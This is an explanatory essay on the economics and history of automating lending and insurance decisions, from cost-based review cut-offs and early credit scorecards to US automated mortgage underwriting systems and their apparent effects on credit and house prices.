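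### Two cut-offs

An organisation can automate only some of its cases. In a common design, a machine scores each case, approves those above an upper cut-off, refuses those below a lower one, and refers the rest to a person.

Suppose a lender can translate the score into *p*, the probability that an applicant will repay. Let *A* be the loss from approving someone who doesn't repay, *R* the loss from refusing someone who would have repaid, and *k* the cost of a review. If reviewers always reach the right answer, the expected costs are:

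- automatic approval: (1 − *p*)*A*
- automatic refusal: *pR*
- review: *k*

Automatic approval is cheaper than review when *p* is above 1 − *k*/*A*, and automatic refusal is cheaper when *p* is below *k*/*R*. Between those cut-offs, the lender should pay for a review.

If a bad loan costs the lender $10,000, wrongly refusing a customer costs it $1,000 in profit, and a review costs $100, the cut-offs are a 10% and a 99% chance of repayment. The upper cut-off is so high because a bad loan costs 100 times as much as a review. An applicant with a 99.8% chance of repaying is an easy case, because a review would cost $100 to avoid an expected loss of $20.

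The cost of a review determines how many cases people see:

| Cost of a review | Refuse below | Approve above |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0.5% | 99.95% |
| $100 | 10% | 99% |
| $500 | 50% | 95% |
| $1,000 | 91% | 91% |

Once a review costs more than *AR*/(*A* + *R*), or $909 here, the middle band disappears. The lender then does best with a single cut-off at *A*/(*A* + *R*) and no human review.

The simplest version of this design is Chow's rule, published in 1970. The rule refers a case when the probability lies between *c* and 1 − *c*, where *c* is the cost of a referral as a fraction of the cost of a mistake (*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020). *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) gives the general form, in which the two kinds of mistake can have different costs.

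Real reviewers make mistakes too, so *k* should include the average cost of those mistakes. It should also include the cost of delaying other cases.

### Freddie Mac's score bands

In July 1995 Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from US lenders, recommended that lenders use credit scores to decide how closely to review each applicant. Lenders had already used these scores for decades on car loans and credit cards. *Credit scoring and small business loans* (Feldman, 1997) summarises the advice as a limited human review for applicants who scored over 660, a full review from 620 to 660, and approval "only with great caution" below 620. People still looked at applications in every band, but the score helped determine how much time they spent on each. Supporters said scoring would speed up the easy loans and leave more time for the hard ones, according to American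 Banker's *Fannie Makes a Commitment to Credit Scoring*.

In *Credit Risk, Credit Scoring, and the Performance of Home Mortgages*, Avery, Bostic and colleagues (1996) used data from three of the largest US lenders and matched the mortgage score in that data to Freddie Mac's bands. The figures below cover about 109,000 new fixed-rate loans without government backing. A loan counts as late if a payment was at least 30 days overdue at any point during the next year.

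| Band | Share of loans | Share that became late | Loans per late loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 660 | 93.6% | 0.2% | about 400 |
| 621–660 | 4.9% | 1.7% | about 60 |
| Below 621 | 1.5% | 4.4% | about 23 |

Most of the late loans, 61%, were in the top band because it was so large, so a limited review there could still make sense. But if a full review cost $100, a lender would spend about $40,000 in the top band for every loan that later became late, compared with $2,300 in the bottom band. Reviewers would also have missed some of those loans.

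The figures may also explain why Freddie Mac advised caution for scores below 620 instead of automatic refusal. More than 95% of the low-scoring borrowers kept up their payments for the year, so even a borrower with a low score was likely to keep paying. But lenders had already approved these borrowers, and the applicants they turned down may have been riskier.

Automating the easy applications can make the hard ones more expensive because, as Feldman points out, the fixed costs of human underwriting then fall on fewer loans. If a department has $100,000 a year in overheads and reviews 10,000 applications, the overhead is $10 per application. If a machine takes 8,000 of them, the overhead rises to $50 for each of the remaining 2,000. The higher cost raises *k*, which narrows the middle band and gives the lender a reason to automate more.

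### Genworth's insurance applications

Genworth Financial, a large US insurer, automated part of its underwriting for long-term care insurance, which pays for services such as nursing at home. Previously, underwriters read scanned application forms and either declined each applicant or assigned a risk category, which set the premium. They followed a manual but also relied on their own experience, so similar applicants could get different answers. Genworth said it wanted to make the decisions more consistent and reduce defects.

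The new system used fuzzy rules, in which an applicant can partly satisfy a condition. An applicant close to a cholesterol limit, for example, might score 0.8 out of 1 instead of simply passing or failing. If the same applicant scored 0.9 for blood pressure and 1 for weight, the system could take the lowest of the three, 0.8, as the overall score for a risk category. It tried the categories from best to worst and chose the first one whose threshold the applicant met.

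Genworth tuned the rules using the costs of different mistakes, much as *A* and *R* set the cut-offs above. Rating customers as too risky meant charging them too much and losing them, while rating them as too safe meant charging too little to cover their claims.

The system returned a case to a human underwriter whenever any part of the system could not reach a definite answer. The first version, in December 2002, fully automated only applications from people with no medical impairments, which were 12% of all applications. In May 2004 Genworth added high blood pressure, the most common condition among applicants, and diabetes, which was also common and led to some of the most expensive claims. That raised the automated share to 19%. Even for automated applications, staff had to type the details from the scanned forms into the system.

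The rules took a fraction of a second to run, but the system only checked for new cases every 15 minutes and sent applicants the answer by post, so speed wasn't the reason for automating these decisions.

Building and testing the system cost more than $1 million. In 2004 it handled about 3,500 applications a week and automated 19% of them, or about 665. Spread over five years, $1 million comes to about $6 per automated application, the same as seven minutes of an underwriter's time at $50 an hour. This excludes the cost of maintenance and typing. Genworth also estimated that it saved $500,000 a year by no longer ordering unnecessary telephone interviews with applicants, which alone could repay the development cost in about two years.

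Underwriters checked every automated decision for the first month or so, then 25%, then 10%, and eventually about 5%. Genworth reported that the automated decisions were almost always correct. But Genworth had started with the easiest applications, so this is only weak evidence of how the system would have done with the other 80%.

### What the comparison leaves out

The lender in the earlier example counted a wrongful refusal as $1,000 of lost profit. If the refusal also costs the applicant $4,000, for instance because they must borrow elsewhere at a higher rate, the full loss is $5,000. The cut-off for automatic refusal should then fall from 10% to 2%, but the lender has no financial reason to lower it.

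Zellinger and Thomson's worked example has the same gap. They estimate the price of a wrong medical diagnosis at $333 by multiplying an average malpractice payout of about $500,000 by the chance that an error leads to a lawsuit, which they put at one in 1,500. The estimate therefore leaves out the harm to the other 1,499 misdiagnosed patients, and a hospital that used it would spend far too little on checking diagnoses.

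An average also doesn't show who is affected by the mistakes. A mistaken rule misjudges everyone it applies to, while an underwriter with a mistaken belief misjudges only the applicants whose files they read, and a colleague may judge similar people correctly. Avery and colleagues warn that credit scores may be unreliable for low-income people because the models often leave out their rent and utility payments. If every lender uses the same score, these applicants can't get a second opinion from another lender.

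A repeated mistake is at least easier to correct once someone finds it, but finding it can take a while. Checking 5% of Genworth's 665 weekly decisions means reviewing about 33. If a faulty rule affected one applicant in 1,000, reviewers would see an affected case about once every 30 weeks.

The comparison also assumes a fixed number of decisions, as Li and colleagues do, but lowering the cost of each decision can increase that number. Ann Schnare, a Freddie Mac executive, argued in American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring* that automation would lower the upfront cost of a mortgage, and that even a $400 reduction would let 8% more African-Americans qualify. Her employer was promoting the technology, but the direction of the effect is plausible.

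Scoring also lets lenders make offers to people who haven't applied, as Feldman notes of preapproved credit cards. Having people read 100,000 applications at $5 each costs $500,000. For the same amount, a lender could score ten million people at 5 cents each, while having people review all ten million would cost $50 million. The lender could then truthfully say that it has far too many cases for human review, but it would have most of those cases only because automated scoring is so cheap.

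## Credit scoring from the 1940s to small business loans

Lenders began scoring loan applicants with pencil and paper, long before a computer could give an answer while the customer waited. Over the next fifty years they bought scoring systems for several reasons, but not because a loan officer couldn't decide a single application in time.

### Durand's break-even point

The first known attempt to choose borrowers statistically was a study of instalment loans, which people took out to buy cars and household goods or to get cash. These loans were "small and numerous" (Durand, 1941, *Summary of Findings*), so lenders already kept their investigations cheap and turned few people away. Durand compared samples of good and bad loans. The good borrowers had usually been in their jobs longer and more often had a bank account. Women were considerably better risks than men, which surprised several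 credit executives. In most of the cash loan samples, income made no difference.

Durand combined these facts into formulas that gave each borrower a rating. In a later chapter, *Appraisal of Results*, he asked whether a lender would gain by rejecting the people with the lowest ratings. Suppose a lender receives $100 from the average borrower. It spends $15 on chasing late payments and covering losses and $60 on everything else, which leaves $25 in profit. If a third of the $60 is overhead, including the cost of investigating the applicant, a rejection saves only the other $40. The lender should therefore accept anyone whose collection costs will be below $60, or four times the average:

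(profit + collection costs + overhead) / collection costs = (25 + 15 + 20) / 15 = 4

Bad loans were four times as common in Durand's lowest-rated group as among all borrowers. If collection costs were also four times as high, rejecting the whole group would barely change the lender's profit. Durand accepted that many lenders might reasonably decide the research wasn't worth its price. He also thought his formulas were too complex for anyone but trained mathematicians.

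### A scorecard that clerks could add up

Some lenders developed their own scoring systems. *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (Poon, 2007) describes a manual system that the Chicago mail-order firm Spiegel reportedly had in the 1950s. Henry Wells designed it, and teams of women ran it with boxes of punch cards and 42-pound calculators.

Fair, Isaac turned credit scoring into a product. William Fair and Earl Isaac founded the company in California in 1956 with about $2,400 and wrote to fifty of the largest US consumer lenders to explain the idea. Only American Investment, a finance company in St. Louis, replied. In 1958 Fair, Isaac supplied it with the first commercial scorecards, sheets of cardboard with points printed on them. By 1960 Fair, Isaac had developed a system for all 800 of the lender's offices.

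Clerks in small towns had to use the cards at the counter, without calculators or any knowledge of statistics. They could add reliably, but multiplication was harder. A typical scoring model multiplies each fact about the applicant by a weight and adds the results. Fair, Isaac did the multiplication in advance and printed the results as points, so a clerk only had to look up the points and add them.

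Willi, in *Development and Interpretation of a Credit Risk Evaluation Instrument*, prints a later scorecard from a medium-sized bank in the American South and works through one applicant:

| Question | Applicant's answer | Points | Range on the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at address | 2 years | 23 | 12–38 |
| Housing | Buying | 32 | 10–32 |
| Monthly housing payment | $600 | 19 | 5–19 |
| People in household | 4 | 36 | 26–52 |
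| Time in job | 5 years | 9 | 4–13 |
| Occupation | Office worker | 25 | 14–38 |
| Savings account | No | 22 | 22–43 |
| Has paid off a bank loan | Yes | 60 | 14–60 |
| Monthly income | $1,800 | 14 | 7–22 |
| **Total** | | **240** | |

Willi suggests rejecting applicants below 170 points, approving those with 240 or more, and sending the rest to a supervisor. This applicant only just passes. Without the paid-off loan, they would have had 194 points and gone to the supervisor.

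Simple arithmetic may have been nearly as accurate as more sophisticated statistics. In 1963 Myers tested several methods on a finance company's applications and found that weighting every useful question equally worked as well as using weights from those statistics, although one variant of them was better at identifying the worst risks.

Making a scorecard took far longer than using one. Fair, Isaac's analysts travelled to loan offices and photographed paper files page by page. Housewives, working at home for a few cents a file, translated the handwriting into codes. Preparing the punch cards for one computer run took weeks. Computers helped to produce scorecards well before they scored applicants. Clerks at the counter still did the scoring by hand, which limited how quickly decisions could be made.

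### What the first buyers paid for

Fair, Isaac offered lenders a choice between fewer defaults on the same number of loans and more loans at the same default rate. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans and 50 default. By selecting borrowers better, without deciding any faster, it might make 1,000 loans with 40 defaults, or 1,200 with 60.

Estimates of this gain could be too generous. In Willi's example, for every 100 applicants, the bank had made 49 good loans and 9 bad ones and rejected the other 42. He projects that a scorecard with a cut-off of 170 would raise the good loans to 66 and cut the bad ones to 7. He assumes that the rejected applicants would pass the scorecard as often as the bad borrowers did, but that 90% of those who passed would repay. Nobody knew whether the rejected applicants would have repaid, because the bank had never lent to them.

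The figures for people the bank did accept are more reliable. For every 100 applicants, the cut-off would have avoided about four bad loans and lost about five good ones. It could still have saved the bank money, because a default usually costs much more than the profit on a good loan.

Scorecards also saved money on credit reports, which cost two or three dollars each. Fair, Isaac designed some cards so that an applicant could reach the pass mark before the lender had to buy a report. A custom scorecard cost about $32,000 to develop, which a lender would recover after skipping 12,800 reports at $2.50 each. A Fair, Isaac analyst told Poon that these savings sometimes covered the development cost.

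### Computers, the courts and the FICO score

In the 1970s lenders also began to automate the processing of applications, which had been clerks' work. Thomas, in *Consumer Credit Modelling*, says that lenders first used scoring to make better and more consistent decisions, and only later automated those decisions to cope with large numbers of applications. In Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms*, the historian Josh Lauer says that having a person vet every application in real time "just took too long". This is mostly a claim about volume, since a loan officer could easily vet a single application.

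Until the mid-1980s, a loan officer typically ordered a credit report, read it and made a judgement, and a supervisor or committee often had to approve larger loans. This took hours at best and sometimes more than a week, according to American Banker's *Building Business on Quick Lending Decisions*. Scoring later let a NationsBank unit that financed purchases through dealers process 3,500 applications a day, as American Banker's *Squeezing more profits from lending* reported. If each took half an hour to read, the unit would have needed about 220 full-time readers.

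Anti-discrimination law gave lenders another reason to use scoring. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, together with later amendments, banned lenders from considering sex, race or religion and restricted their use of age. They could no longer use Durand's finding that women were better risks, for example. But a lender with a scorecard could show a court the evidence behind its criteria and that it had applied them to everyone, which was harder to do with a loan officer's judgement. Willi lists this legal defence as one of the two advantages of statistical scoring. (He also says that federal rules required every commercial lender to have a scoring system, but they only set standards for lenders that chose to use one.)

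Each early scorecard was based on one lender's own customers. In the late 1970s Fair, Isaac began to develop PreScore, which used only the records of credit bureaus, the companies that collect people's repayment histories. Banks used it to decide who should get credit card offers. Previously, they had used lists of requirements and excluded anyone who failed even one, however good the rest of their record.

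The general FICO score went further, because the bureau did the calculation and the lender bought the number. *What Lenders See* (Poon, 2012) describes bureau scores as almost fifteen years old in January 2003, which dates them to about 1989. By 1991 Fair, Isaac had scoring models at all three national bureaus, scaled so that a given score meant the same risk at each. Lenders too small or too new to have enough loans for their own scorecards could now use scoring too. But statistical lending became mainstream only in the 1990s, according to *The Influence of Bureau Scores, Customized Scores, and Judgmental Review* (Nigro).

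### Small business loans and the cost of twelve hours' work

Small business lending is the clearest case of lenders automating to save money. A Business Banking Board study, reported in American Banker's *Credit Scoring* in the mid-1990s, found that traditional underwriting took more than 12.5 hours per loan. American Banker's *Would Credit Scoring Backfire in a Recession?* reported that scoring cut the time lenders spent reviewing an application from an average of 12 hours to as little as 25 minutes.

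At a hypothetical $50 an hour, 12 hours of work costs $600 and 25 minutes costs $21. If a bank lends $20,000 and earns three percentage points more than it pays for the money, its margin in the first year is $600. Reviewing the application by hand would use up that margin, leaving nothing to cover defaults or the time spent on applicants the bank rejected. On a $1 million loan with the same percentage margin, the bank would earn $30,000, so it could afford even a much longer review.

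Wells Fargo used scoring to make small loans on a large scale. *Small Business Loans, Small Banks and a Big Change in Technology* (Feldman, 1997) reports that by June 1996 the bank had lent $4 billion through its pre-approved small business programme, in more than 200,000 loans. The average loan was about $20,000. At 12 hours per loan, the work would have taken 2.4 million hours, or a year's work for about 1,300 people. At 25 minutes per loan, 46 people could have done it in a year. Wells Fargo would have had time to train 1,300 underwriters if the loans had been profitable enough to pay for them.

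Part of the saving came from fewer checks. Fair, Isaac had found that the owner's personal credit history predicted repayment of a small loan better than the firm's accounts did, and its most popular small business system didn't require financial statements. When a firm supplied figures, the software compared them with those of similar businesses but didn't verify them. Latimer Asch, a Fair, Isaac vice president, told American Banker that a detailed check would lose "all the efficiency".

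The saving also depended on how many applications people still reviewed. Chase Manhattan automatically approved the top 10% and rejected the bottom 10%, and its staff reviewed the other 80%. Fair, Isaac recommended reviewing no more than 20%. If a full review still took 12 hours and an automatic decision 25 minutes, the average application would take 9.7 hours with 80% reviewed and 2.7 hours with 20% reviewed.

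Banks were most willing to rely on scores for small loans. *Small Business Credit Scoring and Credit Availability* (Berger and Frame, 2005) reports that 62 of the 99 large US banks that responded to a January 1998 survey were scoring small business loans. All 62 scored loans under $100,000, but only 21% scored loans above $250,000. Just 42% used scores to approve or reject applications automatically.

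### Hours of work and weeks of waiting

Credit scoring also shortened the wait for customers. Barnett Banks reported that its processing time fell from more than three weeks to less than a day, according to Padhi, Woosley and Srinivasan in *Credit Scoring and Small Business Lending in Low- and Moderate-Income Communities*. Three weeks is about 120 working hours, so if Barnett's staff spent the usual 12 hours on each application, it sat waiting for about 90% of that time.

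Padhi and colleagues say that the shorter processing time reduced the personnel cost per loan, but a bank pays no wages for the time an application spends waiting. Scoring could save Barnett at most the 12 hours of work, while the customer got an answer three weeks sooner. Hiring more loan officers might also have shortened the wait, but it would have raised the wage bill. Scoring could reduce both the wait and the wage bill.

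Faster lending can also be riskier. In *Screening and Loan Origination Time*, Bedayo, Jiménez and colleagues (2020) used Spain's credit register to measure the time from a firm's application to its loan. Banks moved faster in booms, especially with riskier firms, and the loans they made faster were more likely to default. The link between speed and default also appeared when the researchers used differences in timing caused by holidays, which makes it less likely that the quick loans simply went to different kinds of firms. This isn't direct evidence against scoring, since a bank can hurry with or without it, but it is a reason to ask whether a lender became faster by cutting delays or by checking borrowers less.

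### Did scoring increase lending?

If the cost of review had kept banks out of small business lending, cheaper review should have led to more of it. In *The Effect of Credit Scoring on Small-Business Lending*, Frame, Srinivasan and Woosley (2001) found that small business loans made up an 8.4% larger share of the portfolio at large US banks that used scoring, equivalent to $4 billion per institution. The comparison can't fully establish that scoring caused the difference, because banks that already planned to expand in this market had the most reason to buy a scoring system.

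Scoring could have increased lending by making each decision cheaper or by telling banks more about the borrower. Frame and colleagues couldn't tell which features of a scoring programme mattered. Berger and Frame summarise a later study of the same survey, which compared banks that bought scores and largely followed them with banks that used their own models and also considered other information. Lending grew mainly at the banks that followed bought scores. These banks used scoring in the cheapest way and learned the least about each borrower, so lower costs are the more likely explanation.

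In *Credit Scoring and the Availability, Price, and Risk of Small Business Credit* (2002), Berger, Frame and Miller found that credit scoring was associated with more small business lending in amounts under $100,000, but also with higher prices and greater risk. They suggest that banks were reaching borrowers who would otherwise have received no loan.

### A randomised trial in Colombia

In *Tracing the Effect of Scores on Small Loan Production*, Paravisini and Schoar (2012) tested credit scoring with a randomised experiment at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to small businesses such as restaurants and taxi drivers. The bank's loan officer visits the applicant's business, home and neighbours, then takes the case to a committee with a manager and a specialist. The committee can approve or reject the loan, send the case to a more senior manager, or ask for more information.

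The trial covered 1,421 applications, averaging about $1,550 each, in eight branches. In the control group, committees saw no score. In one treatment group, they saw it from the start. In the other, they first made a provisional decision, then saw the score and could change their minds.

Committees in the treatment groups spent 16% longer on each case, up from 4.7 minutes, but left fewer cases unsettled. The share they passed to the senior manager or sent back for more information fell from 11% to 6.8%. More than half of this drop occurred before committees saw the score. Paravisini and Schoar suggest that committees made better use of the information they already had, perhaps because a score made their work easier to monitor.

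The overall rejection and default rates didn't change significantly. But the control group had only about eight defaults, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect on loan quality.

The score didn't replace anyone at BancaMia. For every 100 applications, three people each spent about 75 minutes longer in committee, almost four hours in total, and settled about four cases they would otherwise have left unsettled. The score saved labour if each of those cases would have taken more than about 54 minutes of someone's time to settle later, which is plausible if it meant another trip to the applicant's shop.

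## Automated mortgage underwriting in the United States

In the early 1990s, people still decided most US mortgage applications. An underwriter checked each file against a list of limits, many of which came from Freddie Mac or Fannie Mae, the two large government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. One limit applied to the loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan as a share of the home's value. Another, usually 36%, applied to the debt-to-income ratio, which is the borrower's monthly debt payments, including the new mortgage, as a share of monthly income before tax.

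Files that met every limit were easy to approve. If a file missed one, the underwriter had to judge whether something else made up for it, such as a large down payment. That judgment depended heavily on individual experience, according to Golibersuch (1995). But experience taught underwriters little about default because so few mortgages default, as Foote, Loewenstein and Willen point out in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015*. If an underwriter approves 500 loans a year and 1% of them fail, the underwriter has five failures to learn from, most of which happen long after the decision.

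### Refinancing booms and Countrywide's CLUES

When interest rates fall, many homeowners rush to replace their mortgages with cheaper ones. During the boom of 1992–93, borrowers struggled even to get a lender on the phone, and approved loans took two months on average to close, according to *Automated Underwriting* by Gates, Waldron and Zorn (2003), who worked at Freddie Mac. *A Shift in the Mortgage Landscape* (Straka, 2000) explains that lenders had to expand their underwriting staff quickly at such times.

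Countrywide, a fast-growing mortgage company, had faced a "serious shortage of qualified underwriters" in an earlier boom. In 1991 it began to build the Countrywide Loan Underwriting Expert System (CLUES), a program that applies rules taken from human experts. The company expected CLUES to approve a straightforward application in as little as 10 seconds, compared with up to 40 minutes by hand, according to American Banker's *IBM, Countrywide to Offer Expert System for Mortgages*. It hoped to raise productivity by 60% and handle more loans without adding staff.

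*Countrywide Loan-Underwriting Expert System* (Talebzadeh, Mandutianu and Winner, 1995) describes CLUES, which Countrywide began using in February 1993. CLUES received selected information from the application, credit report and property appraisal. It either approved the loan, which Countrywide then funded without further review, or referred it to a human underwriter, and it never refused a loan by itself. Two years later, it was processing more than 8,500 loans a month for over 300 branches. Countrywide said it wanted to increase its branches' capacity and productivity, make underwriting more consistent and reduce the cost of each loan.

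None of those aims required a decision faster than a person could make. At 40 minutes each, 8,500 loans a month take about 5,700 hours, or the work of 38 full-time underwriters. Before automation, underwriters took up to a week to give an answer, Countrywide executive Scott Berry recalled in Bank Systems & Technology's *Countrywide Extends Its Automated Underwriting System*. Forty minutes is less than 2% of a working week, so the files that took longest spent nearly all of that time waiting.

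Berry also said there was "no way" Countrywide could have done so much business without the technology. By the early 2000s, the company was processing more than 150,000 loans a month. Even at two hours per loan, that would have taken 2,000 underwriters. At a hypothetical $50 an hour, they would have cost $180 million a year, or about 4 cents for every $100 that Countrywide lent. The company could probably have paid them, but its lending had more than doubled in two years, so it would have had to find and train about 1,000 of them in that time. It would then have had too little work for them when the boom ended.

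### Rules from people and rules from data

According to Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025), in *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption*, Countrywide's developers wrote the rules for CLUES by observing expert underwriters. Similarly, Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter, released in 1995, mostly automated the company's existing guidelines in its early versions. The paper *Desktop Underwriter* lists more uniform interpretation of those guidelines, lower costs and less discrimination among the system's benefits.

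Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector, which lenders began testing in 1994, weighed all the facts in an application together, using new rules based on a study of which past Freddie Mac loans had gone bad. Ann Schnare of Freddie Mac told American Banker that fixed limits don't let a strength offset a weakness, and can miss an application with several moderate risks that are dangerous in combination. Loan Prospector rated most applications either "accept", which meant Freddie Mac would buy the loan without more analysis, or "caution", which meant a person had to underwrite it.

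Freddie Mac kept Loan Prospector's formula secret, but it published a one-page worksheet from the same line of research. The worksheet added up "risk units", and a loan passed with 15 or fewer. Foote and colleagues work through several hypothetical loans, including these two, each for 90% of the home's value:

| | Borrower A | Borrower B |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score | Over 790 (−16) | 640 (+17) |
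| Debt-to-income ratio | Over 50.5% (+30) | Below 32.6% (0) |
| Total risk units | 14 | 17 |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

Under the old 36% limit, A's debts would have been too high and B's would have been fine.

The debt-to-income ratio turned out to be a weak predictor of default. Borrowers often default because they lose their income, and someone who loses a job can't afford the payments whether those took 30% or 45% of their salary. Loan Prospector accepted ratios as high as 72%, though in the early years generally only for borrowers with strengths such as a high credit score or large savings. Foote and colleagues quote a 1996 article about a self-employed woman in Georgia who earned $19,000 a year and got a mortgage that would take nearly 45% of her income. The system's promoters stressed that she was approved in three days. A person could have approved her as quickly, but many lenders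 would have turned her down.

### Underwriters against the scorecard

Freddie Mac compared the worksheet with human underwriters on about 1,000 loans it had bought from one lender under a programme for lower-income buyers. Scoring 700 of the loans took a few hours, and about half passed. Underwriters then spent six months reviewing all 1,000 and also approved about half, but often different ones. Over their first three years, loans that failed the worksheet were almost three times as likely to go into foreclosure as those that passed. Loans the underwriters rejected did about as well as those they approved. Straka concluded that the underwriters' ratings were hardly better than "flipping coins", if at all.

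Freddie Mac later ran the same loans through two versions of Loan Prospector. In this table, based on results reported by Gates and colleagues, 1.00 is the average rate at which the loans fell 90 days behind.

| Decision by | Share accepted | Late rate, accepted loans | Late rate, other loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriters | 52% | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Loan Prospector, 1995 version | 45% | 0.21 | 1.63 |
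| Loan Prospector, 2000 version | 87% | 0.70 | 3.08 |

The 2000 version accepted far more loans than the underwriters did, and the loans it accepted still performed better.

The test was harder for the underwriters than it appears, because the original lender had already approved every loan, which probably removed the applications that a person could most easily recognise as bad. The 2000 version may have had an advantage, because Freddie Mac built it after seeing for several years how loans from the early 1990s turned out. Freddie Mac was also testing its own product. Still, the gap is large, and if underwriters did this badly on other loans, their review would have been of very little use.

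As Freddie Mac grew more confident in its model, it accepted more applicants. When Gates and colleagues ran applications from 2002 through successive versions of Loan Prospector, the 1995 version accepted 52% of low- and moderate-income households and the 2002 version accepted 83%. Lenders noticed the looser standards early. *Mortgage Automation Threat* (Feldman 1996) reported that the system might accept up to a quarter of the loans that lenders expected Freddie Mac to turn down.

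### Who said it saved money

Freddie Mac claimed in the late 1990s that Loan Prospector cut closing costs by $300 to $650 a loan, according to American Banker's *Underwriting Software Turning Small Lenders Into Bigger Competitors*. Fannie Mae claimed that productivity across the industry, measured as lending per mortgage employee, had risen 14% since 1995. That measure would have risen in a refinancing boom anyway, since lenders made more loans. By 2003 Fannie Mae put the saving at up to $1,500 a loan.

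Both companies were selling the systems, and some of their customers were less positive about the savings. In November 1995 a Loan Prospector approval cost about $400. If Freddie Mac's estimate left out that fee, the result for a lender would have ranged from a $100 loss to a $250 gain per loan. One lender told a trade magazine, "We love LP, but it's still not cost-effective." Another saw no saving after fees, but thought the systems could cut costs "in volatile periods".

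The savings are also too large to come only from faster decisions. At $50 an hour, 40 minutes of an underwriter's time costs $33. Much of the rest of the savings probably came from asking borrowers for less paperwork. A Fannie Mae vice president said that for a fifth to a quarter of its new loans, a verbal check of employment had replaced the pay stub or tax form once required of every borrower. Countrywide also stopped requiring the same full set of documents from everyone, because many of them didn't help predict default. A lender could have made these changes without a computer, but it would have needed the statistics to know which documents to drop.

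Lenders were slow to adopt the systems at first. In the first half of 1997, less than a quarter of eligible loans went through either one. Use rose sharply during the refinancing boom of 1998, when lenders had too much work and would otherwise have had to hire large numbers of underwriters. By 2001, the systems were used for about 60% of the loans the two companies bought.

### Separating the new rules from the speed

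A lender that adopted Loan Prospector got faster decisions and looser rules at the same time, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, in a study revised in 2026, separated them by comparing nine of the first lenders to use Loan Prospector with 17 of the first to use Desktop Underwriter. Both groups automated at about the same time, but until about 1997 only the Loan Prospector group got the new statistical rules.

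Lenders seem to have chosen a system mainly because of existing business ties. Neither company accepted decisions from the other's system, and paying for both was expensive, so a lender that sold most of its loans to Freddie Mac usually chose Loan Prospector, while one that dealt mostly with Fannie Mae chose Desktop Underwriter. Those ties predated both systems, so this is a natural experiment, in which circumstances divided the lenders into groups much as a researcher might have. The comparison would be misleading if lenders that already wanted to lend more had instead picked Loan Prospector for its looser rules.

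Johnson and Tzur-Ilan counted loans of more than 2.5 times the borrower's annual income. At mid-1990s interest rates, with typical property tax and insurance, they calculate that

debt-to-income ratio ≈ other debts + 11% × (loan ÷ annual income)

where other debts are also a percentage of income. If other debts take 8.5%, a loan of 2.5 times income brings the ratio to 36%, the traditional limit. Raising the limit to 50% would let the same household borrow almost 3.8 times its income. On $48,000 a year, that is about $181,000 instead of $120,000.

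They then compared home-purchase loans made between 1992 and 1996 to borrowers in the same ZIP code and income group. After lenders adopted the systems, the share of loans above 2.5 times income rose about two percentage points more at the Loan Prospector lenders than at the Desktop Underwriter lenders, or roughly 10% of the average share of 22%. This difference was similar for richer and poorer borrowers. It was close to zero for loans with federal backing and loans sold to Fannie Mae, which still had to meet other rules. If the Loan Prospector lenders had just become more aggressive, those loans should have grown too.

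Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared the first users of each system with similar lenders that were not among the first users of either. The time from application to closing fell by about four days with Loan Prospector and three with Desktop Underwriter. Refusals came 11 days sooner with Loan Prospector and six days sooner with Desktop Underwriter. The online lenders of the 2010s cut the time to closing by more than twice as much. The underwriting decision was a small part of the two months that a mortgage could take, so even an instant decision couldn't shorten the process by much.

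For people buying homes, then, the new rules mattered more than the speed. Speed may have mattered more for people refinancing. Foote and colleagues found that refinancing times fell sharply between 1995 and 1998 and were still about 10 business days shorter two decades later. They found no such fall for purchases, where the closing date often depends on when the buyer and seller want to move. Other changes in the industry could explain some of the improvement in refinancing. But Johnson and Tzur-Ilan's four-day figure covers only purchases, so it may understate how much automation helped the refinancing borrowers who had caused the bottleneck.

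### Did the new rules raise house prices?

People who can borrow more can bid more for a house. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan measured the 1993 market share, in about 6,400 ZIP codes, of the lenders that would be the first to use Loan Prospector. Where that share was one standard deviation (4.4 percentage points) higher, house prices had risen by an extra 1.8% three years later. Before 1993, prices had followed similar paths in areas with higher and lower shares. A larger share for the first Desktop Underwriter lenders had no clear effect, which suggests that automation without new rules didn't raise prices.

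The price result is less certain than the lending result. Loans from the Loan Prospector lenders had averaged twice the borrower's income and grew by about 5% of income, which made them about 2.5% larger. These lenders' extra 4.4% of the market in the more exposed ZIP codes should have raised the average loan there by only about 0.1%, but average loans relative to income rose by about 4%, so most of the effect must have been indirect. For example, other lenders may have made larger loans once prices started to rise, or buyers may have expected further increases. Something else could also have changed in those places after 1993, but Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found no price effect when they repeated the test with similar lenders that had not been early adopters.

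Foote and colleagues agree that statistical underwriting relaxed income limits in the 1990s, but they think it had only a modest effect on the housing market. They argue that looser limits should matter most to people with low current incomes, so mortgages should grow fastest among them. They find this pattern in the 1990s, when home ownership rose especially among young people who had been to college, many of whom could expect to earn more later. But in the boom of the 2000s, average mortgages grew at similar rates across the income distribution. Foote and colleagues conclude that people at all income levels were borrowing more because they expected house prices to keep rising.

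The two studies differ over who could borrow more under the new rules. If the increase was as broad as Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found, similar growth at every income level doesn't rule out looser rules as a cause of the boom. The studies also differ over timing. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan say that Foote and colleagues assumed lenders adopted the systems as soon as they appeared, but that the gradual adoption of the late 1990s matches the rise in national house prices more closely.

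Johnson and Tzur-Ilan have the better evidence that the new rules affected prices at all, because they compare lenders that automated at the same time. The pattern that Foote and colleagues found in the 1990s began around 1990, several years before Loan Prospector, so some of it must have had other causes. But neither study establishes how much the rules contributed to the national boom. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan calculate that adoption of the two systems could account for a 16% rise in US house prices from 1993 to 2005. They reach that figure by assuming that later adopters had the same effect as the first few lenders and that local price increases add up to a national one, and they advise caution about its size.

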